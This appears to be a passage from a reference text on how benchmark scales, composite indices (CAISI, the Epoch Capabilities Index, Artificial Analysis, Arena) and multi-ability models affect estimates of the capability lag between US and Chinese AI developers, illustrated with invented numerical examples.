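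The choice of scale can also change how large an advance looks. By METR's measure, which Lewis cites, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time, and Opus 4.6 could complete 719-minute tasks at the same rate. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the gain was five points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

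Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points, and that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. But people's impressions are a poor check on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the scale's intervals come from the model's assumptions.

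Lewis accepts that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. A bigger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the new tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration measured with better tests would look the same. If the acceleration is partly an artefact of the new tests, the pre-2024 and post-2024 conversions above differ by too much.

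### What survives a change of scale

Measuring lags in months partly avoids the objection, because months have equal length. To calculate time-to-match on one benchmark, an analyst uses the scores only to find when the leader first scored at least as high as the follower. Replacing every score with its logarithm, or with any other function that keeps the scores in the same order, doesn't change that date or the lag. DeepSeek-R1-0528's time horizon lies between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and o1's in both minutes and log minutes, so its lag is 5.7 to 7.2 months on either scale.

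Lewis accepts that the order of models on a benchmark roughly matches their order in the underlying ability, so this reply works even under Lewis's assumptions. It doesn't work for saturated tests, where chance errors can reverse the order of two models, and it doesn't mean that a month of lag always represents the same difference in capability.

The reply also fails when an analyst uses the distances between scores, as interpolation does. Suppose the leader scored 90% on 1 January and 99% on 1 July, and a follower scores 96% on 1 September. The order of the scores shows only that the lag is between two and eight months. In percentages, 96% is two-thirds of the way from 90% to 99%, so interpolation gives a date of around 1 May for the leader reaching 96%, and a lag of four months. In log-odds, 96% is only two-fifths of the way, so the date is mid-March and the lag is five and a half months.

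Trend lines depend on the scale even more, especially for forecasts. In this invented example, both developers' time horizons double every six months.

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Six months ago | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Today | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |

The backward-looking lag is 12 months on any scale, because the leader had a 60-minute horizon a year ago. The forward-looking lag, the time needed to reach 240 minutes, depends on the scale. It is 12 months if we fit a straight line to the logarithms, which continues the doubling, and about 49 months if we fit one to the minutes. Epoch AI uses logarithms for time horizons because progress has been roughly linear on that scale. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue.

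Backward-looking lags from fitted lines have the same dependence. scaling01's estimate of a 6.1-month lag for Kimi K3 assumes that the spacing of scores on the composite index is meaningful, whereas the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months depends only on the index's ranking of the models.

Changing the unit of the scale, unlike changing its shape, does not affect the lag in months. Ho and colleagues point out that their model fits equally well if every capability and difficulty is divided by the same number and every slope is multiplied by it. In the formula for the lag, the slope and the monthly gain then change by opposite factors, which cancel out. Setting GPT-5 at 150 therefore does not affect the lag.

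Even without fitting a line, the lag can depend on whether we average percentages or log-odds across benchmarks. In the invented example at the start of this reference, the follower scored 91% on science questions and 40% on software repair, an average of 65.5%. The leader's April model scored 85% and 52%, an average of 68.5%, so the leader was ahead by April and the follower's lag in September is five months. Averaging the log-odds instead puts the follower slightly above the April model, because the step from 85% to 91% counts for more. The leader then doesn't catch up until its June model, so the lag falls to three months, even though the models rank the same on each test.

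## How composite indices turn many benchmarks into one scale

Many of the published lags between US and Chinese models come from three composite indices. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. CAISI and Epoch AI build theirs by fitting an item response model, which estimates the capability of the AI models and the difficulty of the tests together.

### An average and a fit on the same scores

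The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders. In this invented example, the basic test has a difficulty of 125 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.10. The software and puzzle tests both have a difficulty of 145, but the software test has WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and the puzzle test has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

| Model | Basic test | Software | Puzzles | Plain average | Fitted capability |
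|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 68% | 69.3% | 148.0 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70.0% | 146.3 |
| C | 85% | – | – | 85.0% | 142.3 |

The plain average puts C first because C took only the basic test, which is easy, but the fit puts C last. A score of 85% on that test corresponds to a capability of 125 + ln(0.85 / 0.15) / 0.10 = 142.3, and C has no other results to change that estimate.

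A and B took all three tests, so they swap places for a different reason. To fit B's capability, we try each possible value, use the three curves to predict B's scores, and keep the value with the smallest total squared error. B's software score alone would put it at 155.6, but a model at that level should score 90% on the puzzles, and B scored 50%. The value with the smallest error is 146.3, which predicts scores of 89%, 53% and 57% on the three tests.

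B's software score is then 17 points above its prediction, and its puzzle score is only seven points below. An extra point of capability hardly changes the predicted software score, so adjusting B's capability estimate does little to reduce that error. The steeper puzzle test therefore has more influence on the result, and A ranks higher because it did better on the puzzles.

The example takes the curves as known. In a full fit, the computer estimates both the curves and the models' capabilities from the same scores. This is circular, because a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard tests. The circularity causes no trouble as long as enough models have taken the same tests.

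### CAISI's index

CAISI fits a one-parameter item response theory model to results on individual tasks, each of which an AI system either solves or fails. In this model, tasks differ in difficulty, but the logistic curve has the same slope for all of them.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Within each field, it weighted every benchmark equally, so SWE-Bench Verified doesn't count for more than smaller tests just because it has 489 problems.

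A benchmark's weight then depends on how many other benchmarks are in the same field. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in CAISI's results table. If the fit used no others from that field, ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth of the total weight, at least three times as much as any of the three school mathematics contests.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. For any two models,

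ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the odds of Opus 4.6 solving a given task should be 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, times those of V4 Pro. If Opus 4.6 has a 90% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro should have a 74% chance. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance, V4 Pro should have 24%, and if Opus 4.6 has 10%, V4 Pro should have about 3%.

None of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table has a gap that wide. The largest is on ARC-AGI-2, where scores of 63% and 46% amount to a twofold difference in odds. This is partly because averaging over tasks of different difficulty shrinks the ratio. Suppose Opus 4.6 has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half, so it scores 50% overall. If V4 Pro's odds are about a third as high on every task, its chances are 74% and 3%, and it scores 39% overall. The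 odds for the whole test then differ only 1.6-fold.

The one-parameter fit gives every task the same slope, so when all the models have taken all the tasks, it ranks them by their weighted total of successes. Averaging the field scores gives the same order. Across the five fields in the May table, GPT-5.5 averages 83%, Opus 4.6 71% and V4 Pro 63%, and their fitted scores are 1,260, 999 and 800.

The fit changes the spacing between models, and it can place models that lack results on some tests. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 result in the table, but CAISI still gave it a score of 749 based on the tasks it was tested on. CAISI also used the fit to estimate V4 Pro's full score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from the challenges it attempted.

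At the extreme, a composite index can place a model on its scale using a single benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from only the 41 exploit-building tasks in ExploitBench, while other models' scores come from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's confidence interval is wider as a result, but its estimate would still be too high or too low if it is unusually good or bad at building exploits compared with other hacking.

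### Reading the lag off CAISI's scale

CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months because its score on this scale was close to GPT-5's. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the US frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way equals only about half a month either way. The choice of tests adds more uncertainty than this.

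CAISI's choice of benchmarks changed between its evaluation of V4 Pro in May and its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, which gave a lag of six months. The July results table omits ARC-AGI-2, which was in the May table, and adds ExploitBench. The May index used 16 benchmarks. CAISI says it fitted the July index to 15, and its appendix describes 15 in four fields, none of them abstract reasoning. CAISI does not restate its weights in July, but if it still weighted fields equally, each field's share rose from 20% to 25%.

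V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Across the five fields in the May table, it trailed by an average of 7.7 points, or 5.3 without abstract reasoning. V4 Pro might therefore also have looked closer on the July tests, so the drop in the lag from eight months to six does not show that the best Chinese model gained two months on the US frontier. Some of the gain is probably real, since GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro on the hacking challenges that both took.

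### Objections to CAISI's index

The most specific criticism comes from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter post about open models. They trace V4 Pro's low score to three benchmarks, objecting that CAISI extrapolated the CTF-Archive-Diamond result from a subset, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

CAISI's table supports the first part of this. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points in the field average. Those three tests account for 7.8 points of the deficit, and the other six roughly cancel out. However, both models score at least 90% on four of those six, so most of them could not have shown a large gap. The three tests Brand and Lambert single out also have the most room for a better model to score higher.

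According to its report, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results. It included private tests because developers cannot have trained on them. It chose the one-parameter model because that model is simple and predicts well, and it used the same scaffold and token budgets for all models to make the results comparable. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running V4 Pro properly.

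Committing in advance is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle whether abstract reasoning deserves as much weight as all of software engineering. That is a judgement about what matters, whichever statistical model is used.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. A national school examination might have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI has 35 models and, in SWE-Bench Verified alone, 489 tasks. The estimated difficulty of each task therefore rests on at most 35 models' results. CAISI, however, argues in a February 2026 report for explicit statistical models of benchmark results in general, partly because they estimate the difficulty of individual items.

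Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI's scaffold is too simple. It gives the model a command line and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert make the same objection to the ECI, so it is not a reason to prefer either index. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in true performance than Lambert does.

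The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap on CAISI's chart with a roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. The two charts could differ without any bias, because CAISI's measures odds and the Artificial Analysis index measures percentages. Suppose a leader scores 80% and a follower 60%, and a year later they score 95% and 75%. The gap is 20 percentage points both times, but the ratio of their odds has grown from 2.7 to 6.3.

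### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fits its index, the ECI, to overall benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, used these scores because results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 a complete table would contain. The method compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark by linking them through other models with overlapping benchmarks.

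Ho and colleagues used least squares to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. This is the method from the example with models A, B and C, except that they estimated the curves too. Epoch AI has since switched the general index to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best one.

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the scores are considered. Epoch AI's prior treats all capabilities and difficulties within a wide range as equally likely. It sets only loose expectations for the slopes and the noise in each benchmark, whose typical size is estimated from the scores. The prior uses no information about a model's developer, release date or computing power. A sampling program then draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, more often drawing those that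 better fit the scores and the prior. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and the published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI rescales each draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

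To receive an ECI, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores close to 0% or 100% reveal little about capability. A model with six scores would not qualify if only three were in that range. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count toward its ECI, including the extreme ones.

The ECI estimates a model's capability from the tests the model took, allowing for their difficulty. It does not fill in missing results or treat them as zeros. This approach works well if the results are missing for reasons unrelated to how the model would have scored. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that analysts who fill gaps in a sparse table of results must account for why the results are missing.

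AI developers choose which scores to publish, and this can bias a composite index. If a trailing developer reports only its model's five best results, the index compares them with other models' scores on the same five tests and overestimates that model. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' reports may be cherry-picked. To limit the bias, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

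### Weights that nobody sets

Some benchmarks influence the ECI far more than others, even though no one at Epoch AI assigns them weights. This is partly because of which tests are available. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out ratings based on people's preferences. Ho and colleagues thought their original pool was probably biased toward mathematics and reasoning.

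A field with many popular benchmarks therefore counts for more than a field with few. CAISI prevents this by weighting fields equally. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same.

Slope and noise matter as well. Near a given level of capability, a benchmark's influence on the estimate is roughly proportional to

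(slope / noise)² × *s* × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the expected score at that level and noise is the typical size of the benchmark's random errors at a score of 50%. The formula follows from the steepness of the logistic curve and the way Epoch AI models errors. Doubling the noise cuts a benchmark's influence to a quarter.

For a model with an ECI of about 145, ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence as WeirdML if the two tests are equally noisy. For a model at 166, WeirdML has about one and a half times as much influence as ARC-AGI. So the effective weights change as models improve, even if the pool of tests stays the same.

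The fit also gives less weight to tests that disagree with the rest. Suppose a pool contains 30 examination-style tests and three tests of long software projects, and models rank differently on the projects. The fit can account for this by giving the project tests shallow slopes or high noise, either of which reduces their influence. A follower that is strong on examinations and weak on long projects would then have a short lag on the index. That lag would summarize the pool fairly but would be a poor guide to how far the follower trails on long projects.

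Similarly, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. How to compute a single number is a separate question from whether that number can describe models with different strengths.

Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and most of the data lies on the flat bottom of the curve. They suggest that users who distrust the pool of benchmarks fit the model to their own selection, or give more weight to the benchmarks they consider relevant. But both options require the judgement that an automatic fit seemed to avoid.

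### The ECI by field

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields, using a method described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their general ECI values, then re-estimates every model's capability from its scores in one field. The calculation is close to the one for models A and B, a least-squares search along known curves. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests.

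The field-specific versions of the index cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming. Epoch AI sets the two anchor models at 130 and 150 in every version, so they are always 20 points apart, even if the higher-scoring model is much better than the other at mathematics and only slightly better at programming.

Fixing the benchmark curves similarly hides fast progress in mathematics from the Math ECI. If mathematics scores rise sharply while general capability rises by a few points, the general fit gives the mathematics tests steep curves. On a steep test, a large rise in scores translates into a small rise in capability. The Math ECI would still show a sudden jump by one model, or a change in how one company's models do relative to others.

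Lags in months can be compared across fields, even though rates of progress in points can't, because stretching a field's scale doesn't change how long one developer takes to match another. For example, a four-month lag in mathematics could be compared with an eight-month lag in software, subject to the uncertainty in both estimates. That uncertainty can be large, because a field's version of the index may rest on as few as two tests. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by resampling each model's results within the field and refitting capability, typically 10,000 times.

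Barry's lag of six to seven months comes from the Cyber ECI, which needs an extra step because the general pool contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI first refits an older version of the index with 34 cyber benchmarks added, then holds the curves fixed and re-estimates capability from the cyber scores. Because the Cyber ECI includes many tests that the general index lacks, a gap between a model's two scores is harder to interpret in cyber than in mathematics. A model can also have a Cyber ECI but no general one, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview does.

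### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand. Version 5.0.1, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives each of four categories 25% of the weight and divides that share among two or three tests.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for simulated business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
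| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes office workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks through a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific tasks through a command line | 15% |
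| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with separate marks for accuracy (10%) and for avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult questions that require expert knowledge or reasoning | 10% |

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives four category scores for the model Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their simple average is 26.05, and the published index score is 26.0.

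Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, so its index does not need to estimate scores for tests that a model skipped. Because the index is a weighted average, it is easy to see why a model's score changed. A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode always adds 1.5 points to the index, whether the model moves from 20% to 30% or from 85% to 95%.

A test's influence on the lag also depends on how widely the models' scores vary, so a saturated test loses nearly all its influence even though its weight in the average stays the same. If all the leading models score between 90% and 95% on a test with a weight of 10%, that test can separate them by at most half an index point. A test with the same weight and scores ranging from 30% to 70% can separate them by up to four points.

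AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage, so Artificial Analysis has to convert its result. AI judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and check each submission against a list of requirements. A statistical fit turns the results into one rating per model, with GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting fixed at 1,000. The index then uses (rating − 500) / 2,000, limited to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25% and a rating of 1,500 as 50%. Because AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the full index. A different divisor would change that figure even if the weight stayed the same.

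Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests in its index. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 still included GPQA Diamond, but version 5.0.1 does not include it. Followers have scored nearly as high as leaders on that test.

Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. To find V4 Pro's lag, an analyst would need to know when a US model first reached 44 on version 4.1. That requires scores for older models on the new tests. An old chart would give a meaningless date because its scores come from an earlier version.

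Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls this index the most popular basis for commenting on the gap between open and closed models. He objects to treating the gap as a single distance, because one number doesn't show which capabilities it covers. The index's revisions strengthen his objection, because a gap that is the same number of points before and after a revision could mean that the follower has kept pace, or that it has fallen behind on the old tests and happens to do better on the new ones.

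### Arena ratings

Arena ranks models by what people prefer. A user sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. As Tunguz explains, the rating system comes from chess. A win against a highly rated model earns more points than a win against a weak one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

On both CAISI's scale and Arena's, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, and CAISI labels its scores "IRT-estimated Elo", after the chess system. But Arena's odds are of beating another model in a vote, while CAISI's are of solving a task, so a 200-point gap on one can't be compared with a 200-point gap on the other.

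Arena has no answer key, so a model can gain rating points through a clearer or more agreeable style as well as through greater ability. But its questions come from users and keep changing, so they are hard to memorise and there is no fixed set to saturate. Ho and colleagues note that, compared with their own method, collecting votes is expensive and the ratings don't show how difficult different benchmarks are.

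Kimi K3's results in July 2026 show how far users' preferences can diverge from performance on hard tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Its developer, Moonshot AI, therefore had no lag behind either US company on that ranking. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had failed to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

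## Whether benchmarks measure one capability or several

Kimi K3 led a ranking of web-page coding but never built a complete exploit. If a single capability determined every benchmark score, lags from different benchmarks should agree, apart from noise and saturation. If models have several capabilities, a follower can be two months behind in one and eight months behind in another, and better measurement will not make the two lags agree.

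In this invented example, models have two abilities, reasoning and agentic work, and the leader gains one point a month in each.

| Developer | Reasoning | Agentic work | Lag in reasoning | Lag in agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 136 | 136 | – | – |
| Follower P | 134 | 128 | 2 months | 8 months |
| Follower Q | 128 | 134 | 8 months | 2 months |

A benchmark that depends equally on both abilities puts both followers at 131, five months behind the leader. If a benchmark depends three-quarters on reasoning, P is three and a half months behind and Q six and a half. Adding questions would make each lag more precise, but the lags would still differ between the two benchmarks. If all three companies keep gaining a point a month, P will still be two months behind on reasoning and eight on the other ability next year.

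The lag on a mixed benchmark also depends on how fast the leader is improving in each ability. Write *w* for the weight on reasoning, *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the leader's monthly gains in reasoning and agentic work, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ for the follower's two lags. Then, if the leader's gains are steady,

lag = [*w* × *g*₁ × *L*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *g*₂ × *L*₂] / [*w* × *g*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *g*₂]

Suppose the leader gains two points a month in agentic work and one in reasoning, and P is still eight months behind in agentic work and two in reasoning. On the equally weighted benchmark, P is now six months behind instead of five, because the lag counts for more in the ability where the leader improves faster.

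### How far benchmarks agree

Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across about 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair, the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so rankings agree almost as well across categories as within them.

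Noise lowers all these correlations, since two tests of the same ability will give somewhat different results by chance. If noise limits the correlations to about 0.79, the correlation between categories is 86% of the maximum. That is only a rough estimate, because two tests in the same category can also measure different things.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so a model that scores high on this component is good at nearly everything. The 12 largest weights, which made up 80% of the total, ranged only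 from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

Other studies attribute more of the variance to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different tests and methods. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its data by estimating each missing score from the five most similar models.

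### Why pooling models from different years inflates agreement

These studies pool models of very different ages. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI points out that models so far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks when the models tested were released closer together.

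The three invented companies show how large this effect can be. Suppose each has released one model a year for four years, always with the same lags. The correlation between reasoning and agentic work is 0.94 across all 12 models, but about zero (−0.04) among the three models released on any one date. Both abilities rise by 12 points a year, and this shared rise hides the differences between the companies. An analyst who saw only the correlation across all 12 models could easily conclude that reasoning and agentic work were one ability.

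Release date explains much of the variation in scores in real data too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. If date explains 60% of the variance on each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their scores still have a correlation of 0.60. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates capability on a single scale, the rank correlation between capability and release date is 0.88 across 757 models.

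However, date does not explain all of the agreement. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. In separate analyses of shorter periods, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this fall to developers starting to specialize, but with only seven models in each period, it could easily be chance.

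Models released at about the same time can also differ greatly in size, and larger models usually score higher on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general factor in a large set of open models was mostly a proxy for size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size.

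Two rival flagship models released in the same month are the same age and often closer in size than the models in these pools. High pooled correlations are therefore weak evidence of whether one rival will lead the other by the same amount on every test. They are better evidence about gaps of several years, but most of the lags that analysts argue over are a few months long.

Even when recent models' scores on two benchmarks are correlated, one score may predict the other only roughly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026 and found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores. But predicting a model's GPQA score from its SWE-Bench score gave a typical error of 8.2 points, more than the range of GPQA scores among the models in CAISI's July table. The five best models on SWE-Bench were within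 1.3 points of each other on that test, but their GPQA scores covered 9.1 points. Part of that difference may come from saturation on SWE-Bench or from developers' different test settings, since most of the scores are self-reported.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

CAISI's 2025 results are hard to explain with a single capability. DeepSeek-R1-0528 beat Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond and two mathematics contests but scored 22 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. If one ability determined all four scores, the more capable model would lead on every test, even if scores rose with ability at different rates on different tests, unless noise or test conditions reversed the order. With nearly 500 software tasks, the chance error in each score is only about two points, which is too small to explain a 22-point gap.

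Epoch AI's second principal component suggests that some of these differences follow a pattern. Epoch AI compared each component with those it found in random data of the same shape, and the second was only slightly larger than chance would produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
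| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

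The statistical evidence for Claudiness is weak, but it is more convincing when we look at who made the models at each end. The analysis used only scores, with no information about developers, so pure noise would be unlikely to put five models from one company at the top and five from another at the bottom. But filling in missing scores from similar models may have made models in the same family look more alike than they are.

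If the pattern is real, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI should be shorter on agentic tests than on vision or advanced mathematics, and Anthropic may lead on the agentic tests. The pattern may change as developers release new models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes that the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

### A model with four abilities

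In September 2026, researchers extended the ECI's method from one ability to four and added groups of humans as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Humans find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy, but most score near chance on GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot rank humans and models correctly on both benchmarks.

In the extended version, each test-taker has four ability numbers, and each benchmark has four positive weights that set how much each ability matters. This version adds the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The S-shaped curve, which starts at the score a guesser would get, then converts the total, relative to the benchmark's difficulty, into an expected score. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

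They named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

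To check whether the extra abilities helped, the researchers estimated how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit. The four-ability version beat the one-ability version by about 1,000 points on their measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33 points. This is strong evidence that one number can't fully describe their data, but not all of that evidence concerns differences between AI developers. The data include humans, whose profiles differ sharply from those of AI models. The data also include many old models, and the legacy ability rests mainly on tests that no one has run on recent frontier models.

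The data were too sparse to identify the four abilities without extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the researchers repeated the fit without extra assumptions, the runs produced two different sets of abilities.

They therefore assumed that a more expert group of humans, such as domain experts, is at least as good at everything as a less expert one, such as skilled generalists. The runs still disagreed, so they also assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before, and by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, but four runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic scale. With three abilities instead of four,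 the runs disagreed even with both assumptions.

The assumptions added only about 107 points of predictive accuracy, so most of the 1,000-point gain seems to come from having more abilities. The evidence for more than one ability is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these particular four.

The second assumption also affects lags calculated for each ability. If a model has few agentic scores, its estimated agentic ability depends partly on its release date and its predecessors. A lag based on that estimate would reflect the assumed pace of improvement as well as the model's test results, unlike a lag from the ordinary ECI.

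### What a benchmark's name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies this concept from psychology to AI benchmarks. People usually use a mathematics benchmark to find out whether a model can do mathematics, but the score may also reflect general capability, memorised questions or errors in the answer key. Similarly, a lag on a software benchmark is evidence of a specific weakness in software only if the benchmark measures something beyond general capability.

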